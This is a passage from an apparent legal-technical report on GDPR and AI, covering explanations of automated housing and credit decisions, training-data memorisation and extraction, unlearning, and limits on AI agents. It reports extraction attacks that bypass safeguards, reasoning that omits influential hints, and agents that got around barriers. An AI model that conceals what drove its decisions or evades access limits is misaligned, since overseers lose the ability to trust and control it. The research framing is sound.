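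Lenders often prefer more complex models because they predict better, but the gain can be small. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, combined five models using a public set of 32,581 loan applications. In the test, the combination identified only six more of 1,422 defaults than a random forest, a common type of model that averages many decision trees. This suggests that additional complexity may bring little benefit, although it does not show that a table of points would do as well, because a random forest is itself hard to interpret.

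Feature attribution, a method for models that people cannot read directly, compares the applicant with a reference and divides the difference in score among the facts about her. A reference who earns €2,500, has been in the job for four years and has missed no payments scores 78 points. The applicant scores 32 fewer: 10 because of her income, seven because of her time in the job and 15 because of her missed payment. The missed payment looks like the main reason. If the reference earned €3,000 instead, income would account for 20 points and become the main reason, although neither the rule nor the applicant had changed.

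Dividing the difference is harder when facts interact. Suppose training had produced a second rule, identical except that missed payments count only if income is below €2,200. The applicant still scores 46. Starting from the first reference, if one changes the income to hers and then adds the missed payment, they cost 10 and 15 points. In the opposite order, the missed payment costs nothing and the income costs 25. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, averages over all possible orders. For fact i among n facts, it calculates

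φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other facts, and v(S) is the score when the facts in S are the applicant's and the rest are the reference's. The result here is −17.5 for income, −7.5 for the missed payment and −7 for the job. LIME, another common method, alters the application slightly many times and fits a simple formula to the model's answers.

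*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) defines a counterfactual explanation as one that identifies a small change to the input that would have led to a different decision. Here it could be "with €200 more income you would have been accepted", which the table shows is exactly true under both rules.

| | Missed payments always count | Missed payments count only below €2,200 |
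|---|---|---|
| The applicant's score | 46 | 46 |
| Points lost through income | 10 | 17.5 |
| Points lost through time in the job | 7 | 7 |
| Points lost through the missed payment | 15 | 7.5 |
| Smallest rise in income that would change the result | €200 | €200 |
| Another applicant with €2,200, three years and two missed payments | Refused with 35 points | Accepted with 65 points |

The counterfactual gives the applicant something she can check and perhaps act on, but it reveals little about how the system treats anyone else. Either one more year in the job or a clean payment record would also have been enough, and the association chooses which counterfactual to give her.

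The association can find such statements without understanding the model, by running altered applications through it. This weakens the mismatch view on this point, since a landlord that cannot interpret the model's parameters can still give the kind of explanation the CJEU was prepared to accept. But the association must have kept the application and the exact version of the system. If a supplier has since replaced the model, the association can no longer test what would have changed the result.

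If the system's output can vary for the same application, one run is not enough to explain a decision. Suppose the association resubmits the unchanged application 100 times and the system accepts it 30 times. Chance was then one of the principles "actually applied", and an honest explanation would have to include it. The applicant would also have a strong reason to contest the refusal.

If the system is a language model, the association can also ask it why it refused her. The answer is easy to get and reads well, but *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a language model produces such an account the same way it produces its prediction, without access to information about how it made that prediction. Asking for reasons may also influence the decision itself.

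### Whether explanations match what the system computed

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model behaved. The evidence that attribution methods are faithful is mixed. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) checked two of them, SHAP and LIME, on sets of models that predicted about equally well. On Californian house-price data, both methods failed its faithfulness test 6 per cent of the time. On wine-quality data, where the chemical measurements are correlated, SHAP failed 26 per cent of the time and LIME 20 per cent. Both did far better than random attributions would have. Correlated facts are also common in credit and housing applications, where income, age and time in a job tend to rise together.

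In Pratama and Tseng's credit system, the explanation methods SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten highest-ranked features, but their agreement on the order was too weak to rule out chance. The choice of method could therefore change which reason an applicant is given as the main one. Pratama and Tseng also had a small language model write a short rationale from the leading factors. In the one case they audited, it described three of the four factors as increasing the risk when the attributions showed them reducing it. A stronger model would probably make fewer such mistakes. But the prompt had already restricted the model to the factors supplied, so their advice to check the text after it is written seems sound.

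Checking an explanation requires a test of faithfulness, and these tests can conflict. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three established tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test keeps only the facts named in the explanation and checks whether the model still reaches its result. Another removes those facts and checks whether the result weakens. Suppose an applicant had two problems, each serious enough for a refusal, and the landlord named only one. The explanation would pass the first test, because that problem alone leads to a refusal, and fail the second, because the refusal stands without it.

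Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of test depends on what the explanation is for, and they apply this to the notices in which US lenders must list the "principal reasons" for refusing credit. Under the GDPR, the explanation is meant to let the person contest the decision. That favours naming both problems, since an applicant who disproved only one would gain nothing.

Language models can explain their own decisions poorly. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on three tasks, including predicting from age and education whether someone earned over $50,000 a year. They collected each model's prediction for every combination of facts, so they knew exactly where its answers changed. They then asked the model which facts would have to be different for it to predict the opposite.

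Without further instructions, the models usually named a change that reversed the prediction but was far larger than necessary. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 described the largest house in the dataset 46 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked for the smallest sufficient change, the share of answers that reversed the prediction on the income task fell from 97 to 36 per cent on average. An applicant who relied on an answer that was too small a change might find a better-paid job and be refused again.

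These models date from 2025 or earlier, and larger models appear to do better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) had ten openly available models edit film reviews and pairs of sentences to reverse the models' own classifications. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. But when the researchers told the models to identify the key reasons first, the explanations became more convincing, because the edits came closer to the reasons people had marked, and less accurate, because the edits reversed the classification less often.

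Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a controller might want to use that text as its explanation. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 advanced models. For most general-purpose models, the answer depended on the missing sentence less than 18 per cent of the time. A good argument may survive the loss of one sentence, so this does not prove that the reasoning had no effect on the answer. In a more worrying experiment, cited in *Lie to Me* (2026), Cornish and Rogers gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 hints while it solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints almost 95 per cent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. If a letting system used an applicant's postcode in the same way as a helpful hint, its written reasoning might never mention the postcode.

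Other results are more favourable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had other models predict a language model's behaviour with and without its explanations. The explanations improved the predictions for every model tested, and at best they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Plunkett (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, found that models trained to give certain attributes set weights could report those weights accurately, and that further training improved their reports.

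A model's account of itself therefore contains real information. A controller cannot tell from the text whether a given account is right, but it can often find out by testing. If, according to the account, €200 more income would have changed the result, the association can add €200 to the income on the application and run it again. If the association sends out the account without such a test, it has little basis for claiming that the account describes what the system did.

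### Explaining, predicting and changing the rule

An organisation can explain a past decision without being able to predict the next one. The association can find by testing that €200 more would have secured the flat, and still not know what the system will do with tomorrow's applicant until it has run the application. Even if it could do both, it may have to ask the supplier to change the rule if it only licenses the model.

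Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR requires an explanation of the past decision. Article 86 of the AI Act similarly lets people affected by certain high-risk systems obtain from the deployer an explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken", as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out. Article 86 covers decisions based on a system's output, so it can apply even when a person made the final choice, which would usually put the decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

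Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require the controller to inform people about the system's logic and the envisaged consequences around the time it obtains their data, which is normally before any decision. A general account of what the system considers and what may follow should satisfy this. The GDPR's rules on explanation do not require the controller to predict individual results, so the association can meet its duty to explain the refusal without having been able to foresee it, provided that it can reconstruct it afterwards. The PNR Directive is stricter, because it requires criteria to be fixed in advance and regularly reviewed to reduce the number of people wrongly flagged.

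If an applicant successfully contests a refusal, staff can offer her the flat without changing the system. But an explanation may show that the rule is unlawful. Suppose the association deletes the mention of chemotherapy from her application, and the system then accepts her. The refusal relied on health data, so it was unlawful unless an exception in Article 22(4) applied. Reversing it would not help the next applicant who mentions an illness. If neither the association nor its supplier can keep health data from affecting the result, the association may not let the system decide who gets a flat.

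## Control over what a trained model keeps and says about people

The letting system worked on applications the association had given it. A language model can also disclose information from its training data, which the association has never seen. Suppose the association puts a chatbot on its website and a visitor asks about a former caretaker. The chatbot gives his private telephone number, which the model retained from an old forum post. When another visitor asks, it answers that the association dismissed him for theft, which is false and appears nowhere in the training data.

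The association could have restricted the chatbot to questions about repairs, but it cannot remove the number from the model. The developer can change the model, but may not know that the number is in it.

### How personal data stay in a model

Training reduces a language model's error in predicting the next token. General patterns such as grammar are enough to predict most text, but no pattern predicts the digits of a telephone number. The error on those digits falls only if the model's parameters encode that particular number. The parameters do not store the number in one identifiable place, because they also serve many other purposes.

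Researchers usually test for memorisation by giving a model the first part of a passage from its training data and checking whether it reproduces the rest word for word. Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, could reproduce at least 1 per cent of its training data. Memorisation increased with model size, the number of times a passage occurred in the data and the length of the opening supplied.

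A single attempt can miss a memorised passage because the software draws tokens at random. The probability q that a passage appears is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.95, q is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. The probability of getting the passage at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, which is about 96 per cent for 40 attempts. A developer that tests each passage only once will therefore underestimate what a persistent user can obtain.

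The test also requires the training data, which usually only the developer has. In *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, a submission to Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Pesch (2025) argues that the accountability principle should lead developers and deployers to produce their own research on these risks instead of assertions. The demand is reasonable for developers, who can measure retention even if they did not plan it. The housing association can test what its chatbot says about people, but it cannot compare the answers with training documents it does not have.

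### What researchers have extracted

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-2 generate large amounts of text and examined 1,800 passages they suspected were memorised. They traced 604 of these to the training data, including some with names, telephone numbers and addresses. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. After a while it began to produce training data instead, and about $200 of queries yielded more than 10,000 memorised passages.

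Both studies concern old models, but later safeguards have not ended the problem. For *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, published in January 2026, Ahmed and colleagues gave four commercial models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked for more. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8 per cent and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced 70.3 per cent without a bypass. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused to continue after about 4 per cent. Newer models have since replaced all four.

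A famous novel is an extreme case, because the web contains many copies and quotations of it, while a caretaker's telephone number may appear there once. The study therefore shows that safeguards against reproduction can fail, but not how many people's details a model holds. Pesch thinks that number cannot be foreseen, but she rejects the general claim that personal data is especially unlikely to be extracted from language models. She adds that the risk depends on the product. A feature that transcribes voice messages is far less likely to disclose training data than a public chatbot that researchers constantly attack.

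### Whether the model itself contains personal data

Storing a model that contains personal data counts as processing those data, so its developer is processing them, and people may be able to demand that the data be erased. HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection authority, concluded that language models store no personal data. Software splits all text into tokens before training, so the name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model holds only mathematical relationships between such fragments, for instance that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does. The authority took these relationships to reflect linguistic patterns and not information about a particular Mia Müller. It contrasted tokens with IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, which the CJEU has treated as personal data because they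 point to a particular person or that person's property.

The paper's second argument concerns effort. Under the CJEU's case law, a means of identification counts only if it is lawful and does not take disproportionate time, money or labour. Extraction requires expertise and access to the training data, and it might be illegal under German law. The authority gave little weight to the $200 spent on the ChatGPT study, which covered the queries but not the researchers' time or the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text.

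Under the Hamburg paper's reasoning, nobody can demand erasure from the model itself, because the GDPR's rights apply only to an AI system's inputs and outputs. The caretaker could ask the association to correct or erase the chatbot's answers about him, but not ask the developer to change the model. An organisation could also use a model lawfully even if its developer had trained it unlawfully. The authority still advised organisations to install filters against extraction.

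Five months later, the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) reached a different conclusion. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting any data subject's personal data directly from the model, and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not, are both insignificant. The assessment must consider all the means the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking account of cost, time and technological developments. A public model therefore needs more testing than one that only employees can use.

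The EDPB has the better argument about tokens. The individual letters and digits in a printed directory carry no information about anyone, but their order does. The Hamburg authority is right that a model can match its training data by coincidence. That is plausible for a common phrase, but the chance of correctly guessing eight digits of a telephone number is 1 in 100 million.

The argument about effort is stronger, but it conflates proving that a model memorised a phone number with using the number. A researcher needs the training data to prove memorisation, but a stalker can call the number without it. Pesch notes that users can extract training data from a chatbot with questions as simple as "Who is ...". VISCHER (2024), a Swiss law firm, takes a middle position. It treats the prompt as the means of identification, so one must decide for each application whether anyone is reasonably likely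 to enter it. People will certainly ask a public chatbot about politicians, but they are less likely to ask a chatbot about a caretaker unless it belongs to his former employer.

The Hamburg authority may have abandoned its view at a court hearing in Cologne in May 2025. According to Pesch's *AI hot mess*, two people who attended reported that it did, but one of them was involved on the plaintiff's side, and the minutes do not record what the authority said. Germany's federal commissioner, BfDI (2025), accepts that language models can reproduce personal information word for word. Neither the Hamburg paper nor the EDPB's opinion binds the courts, and the CJEU had not ruled on the question when they were published.

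The opinion combines elements of the strict and proportionate views. A developer that passes tests against well-known attacks has shown only that its model resists those attacks. If its documentation does not allow an authority to confirm that it took effective measures to anonymise the model, the authority may find a breach of Article 5(2), so uncertainty counts against the developer. But the opinion allows an "insignificant" risk, which need not be zero. Suppose the training data mention 50 million people, and each has a one-in-a-million chance that someone can extract their details. On average, 50 people's details will be extractable. Each person's risk looks insignificant before testing, but once the developer has found the people whose details can be extracted, the risk to them no longer does. Because the test applies to "any data subject", the developer could not then call the model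 anonymous merely because everyone else was safe.

### Models that developers trained unlawfully

The EDPB distinguishes three scenarios in which a developer had no legal ground for using personal data in training:

1. **The developer uses the model itself, and personal data remain in it.** The authority decides case by case whether training and use have separate purposes and how far the first breach affects the second. If the developer relies on its legitimate interests to justify the use, the unlawful training counts in the assessment.
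2. **Another organisation uses the model, and personal data remain in it.** That organisation must show that it made an appropriate assessment of whether the developer had trained the model unlawfully. It should consider where the data came from and whether an authority or court had found an infringement.
3. **The developer anonymises the model before anyone uses it.** If running the model really involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the earlier breach does not carry over. The GDPR still applies to any new personal data that users enter.

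The housing association is in the second scenario. The EDPB does not expect it to inspect training data it cannot obtain, and the required depth of its assessment depends on the risk. This is close to the proportionate view, and it answers part of the mismatch objection because it requires only what a customer can find out. But the association could not ignore a published ruling against the developer. A provider's declaration under the AI Act that a high-risk system complies with data protection law would be useful evidence, but not conclusive.

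In the third scenario, an authority can still act against the original unlawful training, so cleaning up the model does not guarantee that the developer keeps the benefit. The authority can impose a fine, order the developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset or, if that is impossible, order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model. The order must be proportionate, so the authority may consider whether retraining would solve the problem and is technically and financially feasible.

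### False statements about named people

Two complaints by noyb, a campaign group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, concern false statements by ChatGPT. The first, filed in Austria in April 2024, was about a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. It could block answers that mentioned the person, but this would also suppress accurate information. The Austrian authority passed the complaint to the Irish Data Protection Commission, which was still handling it in March 2025.

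That month, noyb filed the second complaint, this time in Norway. Arve Hjalmar Holmen had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this was true, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. ChatGPT had since begun to search the web and no longer gave this answer. noyb argued that the false information might remain in the model, and asked the Norwegian authority to order its removal and impose a fine. It is unclear whether either authority has reached a decision. Italy's authority also raised the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers in its case against OpenAI.

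*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and colleagues, explains such errors statistically. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only from its training data. If a fact occurs there just once, the model has difficulty distinguishing it from a plausible falsehood. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20 per cent of birthdays occur exactly once in the training data, a model should be expected to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after its initial training. Such errors are therefore more likely for people who rarely appear online than for celebrities.

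Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but common tests discourage this by awarding one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing a birthday therefore raises the expected score slightly and can never lower it. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a model is right with probability p, its expected score for answering is then p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. Developers thus have considerable influence over how often a model invents facts, even though they cannot foresee which ones it will invent.

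Error rates vary widely between models. OpenAI tests its models with PersonQA, a set of questions about publicly known facts about people. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (April 2025) reports hallucination rates of 33 per cent for o3, 48 per cent for o4-mini and 16 per cent for the older o1. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that the reasoning version of GPT-5 had an error rate 65 per cent below o3's on typical ChatGPT questions, with web search available. The models of late 2026 are much stronger and probably make even fewer errors. But the caretaker could not learn from an average over well-documented people how often a model makes false accusations against someone like him.

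On the strict view, the accusation of theft breaches the accuracy principle however rare such errors are, and the developer must prevent them or, if it cannot, stop the model from answering questions about private individuals. On the proportionate view, the developer must take reasonable steps, such as training the model to abstain when unsure, having it check sources and correcting errors that people report. The wording of the accuracy principle partly supports both views, but the accusation is best treated like the boiler email, as a breach of Article 5 however careful the developer was.

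Correction is particularly difficult because there may be no stored statement to correct. A model may produce a false accusation about someone in one answer out of 50, and never in the same words. Pesch argued in August 2025 that researchers lacked reliable methods even for detecting such inventions. The Hamburg authority would apply the right to rectification to the output, which is sensible but limited, because deleting one answer from a chat log does not stop the next user from receiving a similar one.

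### How developers can remove someone's data

The most thorough method is **retraining**, in which the developer deletes the caretaker's number from every document in the dataset and trains a new model from scratch. The new model cannot have memorised the number, although it can still invent things about him. Retraining for each request would be extremely expensive. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposed splitting the data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. With 20 equal parts, one deletion would require repeating only about a twentieth of the training. This does not help a developer that has already trained a single large model on all the data.

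A developer could instead collect erasure requests and leave those people's data out of its next model. But Article 17 requires erasure "without undue delay", and users would keep using the old model until the next one was ready.

**Machine unlearning**, in the approximate form usually used for language models, changes the existing model. In a common version, the developer collects the passages to remove and a sample of other text. Software then repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce K − λF, where F is the model's average prediction error on the passages to remove, K is its average error on the other text, and λ is the weight given to removal. The model becomes worse at predicting the caretaker's number while remaining about as good at everything else. The developer stops when the model no longer reproduces the number in tests.

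A model can pass these tests and still retain the information. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took models that had undergone unlearning and rounded their parameters, which is often done to run a model on cheaper hardware. Before rounding, the models retained on average 21 per cent of the knowledge they should have lost. This rose to 83 per cent after rounding to four bits per parameter. The unlearning had changed the parameters so little that rounding largely reversed it.

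Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, had models unlearn a set of facts and then retrained them on some of those facts. The models recovered 88 per cent of their original accuracy on the other facts, even though nobody could have guessed these from the ones used in the retraining. Newer methods may work better, but these results show why a developer should test whether someone who can alter the model could recover the unlearned information, and not only ask the model a few questions.

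Unlearning can also harm other people. Pesch writes that removing data from a language model is usually laborious but possible, contrary to providers' claims, and that it can make the remaining data easier to extract. By removing the caretaker's data, the developer might expose somebody else's. Pesch therefore thinks a filter could adequately protect people's interests in some cases.

An **output filter** checks a model's answers before the user sees them, without changing the model itself. It compares each answer with a list of blocked names or passages, or uses a second model to search for personal data, then removes the match or withholds the answer. Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a filter that blocked every exact copy of a training passage. The model still produced the same content with small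 changes, such as different spacing or capital letters.

A filter can also block too much. In late 2024, ChatGPT broke off any answer containing the name David Mayer, which many people share. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. A filter on the caretaker's telephone number would block fewer answers about other people than one on his name, but it would not stop the false accusation of theft.

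### What counts as erasure

Article 17(1) requires a controller to erase personal data on certain grounds, for instance if it processed them unlawfully or the person successfully objected. It mentions neither cost nor feasibility. Article 17(2) mentions "available technology and the cost of implementation", but only for the duty to tell other controllers about an erasure request after the data have become public. This contrast supports the strict view that the erasure itself must succeed. The developer of a model that anyone can download cannot recall the copies, but under Article 17(2) it must take reasonable steps to inform the controllers using them.

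Erasing a person's data from a model does not have to remove every trace of them. If the EDPB's test for anonymity also applies to a single person, the developer has erased the data once nobody is reasonably likely to extract them from the model. Unlearning could meet that standard if the developer tests it well enough. A filter normally could not, because the assessment must include direct access to the model, which the developer itself has.

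The EDPB lists output filters and techniques for removing data after training among measures that may help justify processing based on legitimate interests. It also suggests letting people report memorised data so that the developer can reproduce the problem and evaluate unlearning methods. But it warns against confusing these additional measures with what the GDPR already requires. So a filter may help justify keeping data in a model without satisfying a valid request to erase them.

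| Method | Strict view | Proportionate view |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the data | Sufficient, once the developer withdraws the old model | Sufficient, but often more than the law requires |
| Unlearning | Sufficient only if testing shows that recovery is insignificantly likely | Sufficient if the developer tests it against known attacks and the remaining risk is small |
| Filter on a model that only the developer hosts | Not sufficient | Possibly sufficient for less sensitive data, if removal would be disproportionate |
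| Filter supplied with a downloadable model | Not sufficient | Probably not sufficient, because users can remove it |

A practical argument for the proportionate view comes from the related duty to stop processing someone's data after they object. In *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data*, Barczentewicz argues that an absolutist reading of that duty would effectively ban the technology, because no company could comply. A defender of the strict view can reply that the developer chose to train on data it could not later remove. It could have excluded forum posts, replaced names and telephone numbers with invented ones, or given people time to object before training. The EDPB lists all three kinds of measure, and they cost much less before training than removal does afterwards.

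If well-tested unlearning could remove the caretaker's number, retraining a large model would be hard to justify. If unlearning did not work, a filter would still leave the number in the model, so the strict view seems closer to Article 17. Because an authority's orders must be proportionate, it could still give the developer time to comply or accept a filter until the next model replaced the old one. An agent's stored notes are simpler to deal with because an operator can usually delete them like any other file.

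### Proposed rules on training and sensitive data

The Digital Omnibus would bring part of the proportionate view into the GDPR's text. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German trade report, the Council's October position contains a new Article 88bis on AI. It would allow companies to process personal data to develop and operate AI systems on the basis of their legitimate interests, without consent. Many already rely on this ground, but its use for training is legally disputed. KIberblick expects that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, who would keep their right to object.

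*AI* (2026), by the campaign group noyb, argues instead that the same provision would automatically treat companies' interests as overriding, and that the safeguards it mentions apply to all processing anyway. KIberblick's reading fits better with the reference to Article 6(1)(f), which includes a balancing test. But courts might well take an express mention of AI as a sign that the balance should usually favour the company.

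Sensitive data present a harder problem under existing law. The EDPB's opinion quotes a 2023 CJEU judgment on datasets whose sensitive and other data could not be separated when the controller collected them. Under that judgment, processing the whole dataset is prohibited if it contains a single sensitive item and no exception in Article 9 applies. Read literally, this would rule out most training on large collections of web text. Yet in May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users. heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports that the training may involve sensitive data, and that Germany's federal commissioner called the decision "unbelievable".

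The Commission proposed an exception for sensitive data, and the Council has kept a version of it. According to an earlier Council paper, the exception would apply only if the controller does not aim to process sensitive data but some remain in the development or operation of the AI. Under the October text, as KIberblick describes it, a company that finds such data must delete them. If deletion is technically impossible, the company must keep the data out of the system's outputs and away from third parties.

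This fallback would make a filter lawful where removal fails, at least under Article 9. It would not obviously change the right to erasure in Article 17, so someone whose diagnosis remained in a model might still demand more than a filter. In arguments about the present law, defenders of proportionate care can call the proposal a clarification, while defenders of the strict view can argue that legislators would not need to add an allowance for technical impossibility if the GDPR already contained one.

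The Council would also add an Article 25a on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. Such data would not count as personal for a recipient who could not identify the people it describes. A developer could therefore buy pseudonymised training data more easily, but the GDPR would apply again if the developer passed the data to someone who could identify those people.

None of this was law in December 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the camps in Parliament were still far from agreement in early October. A developer that leaves health data in a model behind a filter cannot rely on the proposed exception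 until the two institutions agree.

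## Control over what an AI agent does with personal data

The housing association decides which files its repair agent can open, which programs the agent can use and whom it can write to, but the association cannot remove the caretaker's telephone number from a language model. It therefore has more control over the agent's actions than over anything the model retained in training. How much more depends on whether the limits it sets hold, and in 2026 several agents got around barriers.

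### Purposes, data and recipients that nobody planned

Purpose limitation is harder to maintain when an agent sets its own subtasks, because each subtask can have a purpose of its own. A housing association's agent that is asked to book a boiler repair may search the tenant's old messages for times when she is usually at home, notice that she once missed an appointment, and start assessing how reliable she is. Each step follows from the one before, but nobody asked for an assessment of the tenant. The association must tell her about a new purpose before using her data for it, but an agent can adopt and complete a subtask in seconds.

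As a partial remedy, the AEPD's guide suggests that an administrator set the main steps of a procedure manually and leave only the details of each step to the agent. For repairs, the steps might be to identify the fault, choose a contractor, agree a date and inform the tenant. The agent could still do something unintended within a step, but no step calls for it to rate the tenant.

Minimisation is difficult because an agent has to read documents to find which ones contain useful details, so reading everything often improves its results. The AEPD wants controllers to stop agents from relying on "brute force", meaning sheer volume of data, and to apply minimisation to each operation separately. For example, software that sends an email needs the recipient's name but has no reason to analyse the text, while a grammar checker does not need the name. The risk of processing too much data is greatest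 with research agents, which can go through hundreds of web sources. If the association asked one whether a plumber did good work, the answer might include details of the plumber's divorce.

An agent may also add recipients of personal data when it calls on outside services for maps, translations or summaries to finish a task. The AEPD classifies these services by what they receive. A service that only supplies opening hours, and cannot link the request to anyone, has no role under data protection law. One that receives personal data to carry out part of the task is normally a processor. An agent that picks a translation service halfway through a repair has therefore picked a processor for the association, probably without the contract that Article 28 requires. The agent might also accept the service's terms or consent to something on a user's behalf. The service's provider may then want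 to use the data for its own purposes, such as training models, which the Irish authority addressed in December 2026 for private messages.

The AEPD does not regard any of these problems as inherent to agents. Using an agent instead of a clerk may even reduce the amount of data processed, because websites can no longer track the clerk.

### Memory kept across tasks

A language model by itself carries nothing over from one task to the next, so developers add memory as a separate component. The AEPD distinguishes short-term memory, which lasts for one run, from long-term memory, which can contain facts, past events and rules for doing a job. For the boiler agent, these might be "this tenant has had surgery", "the contractor came sooner when I mentioned the surgery" and "mention illness when a repair is urgent".

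The rule is the hardest of these notes to deal with because it contains no personal data. An operator that searches the agent's memory for the tenant's name, or for personal data in general, will not find it. The rule will remain after the association has erased everything about the tenant, and it could lead the agent to disclose other tenants' illnesses for years.

Memory also makes it harder to comply with the principle of storage limitation, because many systems keep everything by default. When a system deletes notes after a fixed time, their number levels off at the rate of new notes multiplied by that time. If the association books 50 repairs a week and the agent makes one note about the tenant for each repair, a 13-week limit would keep the memory at about 650 notes. Without a limit, it would hold 13,000 after five years, most of them about repairs finished long ago.

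An agent often does not need the personal data in the records it keeps. The AEPD discusses a customer service agent that stores past complaints to improve its later answers, and asks whether it must also store the customers' data. For example, a note that a boiler model often has a faulty valve is useful for the next repair even if it names no customer.

### Limits that hold whatever the agent plans

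Limiting an agent's access does not require forecasting its behaviour, because the limits reduce the number of things it could do. An agent that can read R pieces of information and write to W recipients can make at most R × W different disclosures of that information. If the boiler agent can read 40 documents on each of 2,000 tenants and email 500 contractors, it can send a document to a contractor in 40 million ways, too many for anyone to check. If, for one repair, it can read only an address, a telephone number and a fault description, and write only to one contractor, it can make only three disclosures, all of which the association intends.

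**Restricted access** reduces R. The AEPD recommends defining which services and data stores an agent may use for each kind of processing. The agent then cannot disclose data it cannot reach, but a file it can reach may contain more than its label suggests. For example, a tenant may write in her repair request that she is just out of hospital and needs the heating on. For free text like this, the AEPD suggests that software first extract the details the task requires and remove the rest, but such software will sometimes miss things.

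**Approved tool lists** reduce W. The operator keeps a catalogue of services, including their versions, and allows each task to use only some of them. The agent then cannot send data to a translation service that nobody has vetted, or call a service that the model has invented. The list does not limit what the agent sends to approved services. For that, the AEPD recommends rigid formats. If the contractor's booking form accepts only an address, a telephone number, a date and one of 30 fault codes, the agent has no field in which to mention the surgery, but it would have one if the form added a box for "other remarks".

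**Step limits** stop an agent after a set number of actions, and circuit breakers stop it when it repeats itself or opens unusually many records. Both limit the amount of harm. For example, an agent that can open only five tenant files per task can expose the data of at most five tenants each time. Neither safeguard would have stopped the boiler email, which took only one file and one message.

**Separated memory** keeps the notes on each task, case or user apart. If the software opens only the current tenant's notes, the agent cannot bring up her neighbour's illness when handling her repair. The separation works only if the software enforces it. The AEPD points out that switching off storage is different from telling an agent to disregard what it has stored. A time limit guarantees that no notes are kept beyond it, provided that deletion also covers the copies in logs and outside services.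 When one language model serves the whole organisation, its log would combine data from repairs, rent and complaints. The AEPD advises that such a shared component keep no record of content, and that the controller keep a separate log for each purpose.

### Approval, reversal and logs

Human approval cannot give the same kind of guarantee. The AEPD recommends it before irreversible actions, including permanent deletions, payments and sending messages, and before unusual ones, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Software can hold every message until somebody clicks "send", but that person may still miss the problem. A reviewer who sees only the draft might assume the tenant mentioned her surgery in the repair request. The error would be much easier to spot if the screen also showed that the sentence came from an old complaint.

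Approving every message would also use up much of the time the agent saves. The association could let routine forms go out automatically and hold for approval only messages with free text, attachments or a new recipient. This depends on software sorting the messages correctly, which is easy for attachments and harder for sensitive content.

Making actions reversible protects the accuracy and availability of data. The association can cancel a booking, restore an earlier version of a record and recover a deleted file from a backup, but it cannot undo a disclosure once a contractor has read the data. A delay before sending helps a little, because the association can still cancel the message before anything is disclosed.

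Logs alone do not stop an agent from doing anything. They help only if they are complete, the agent cannot alter them, and staff or software read them while the information is still useful.

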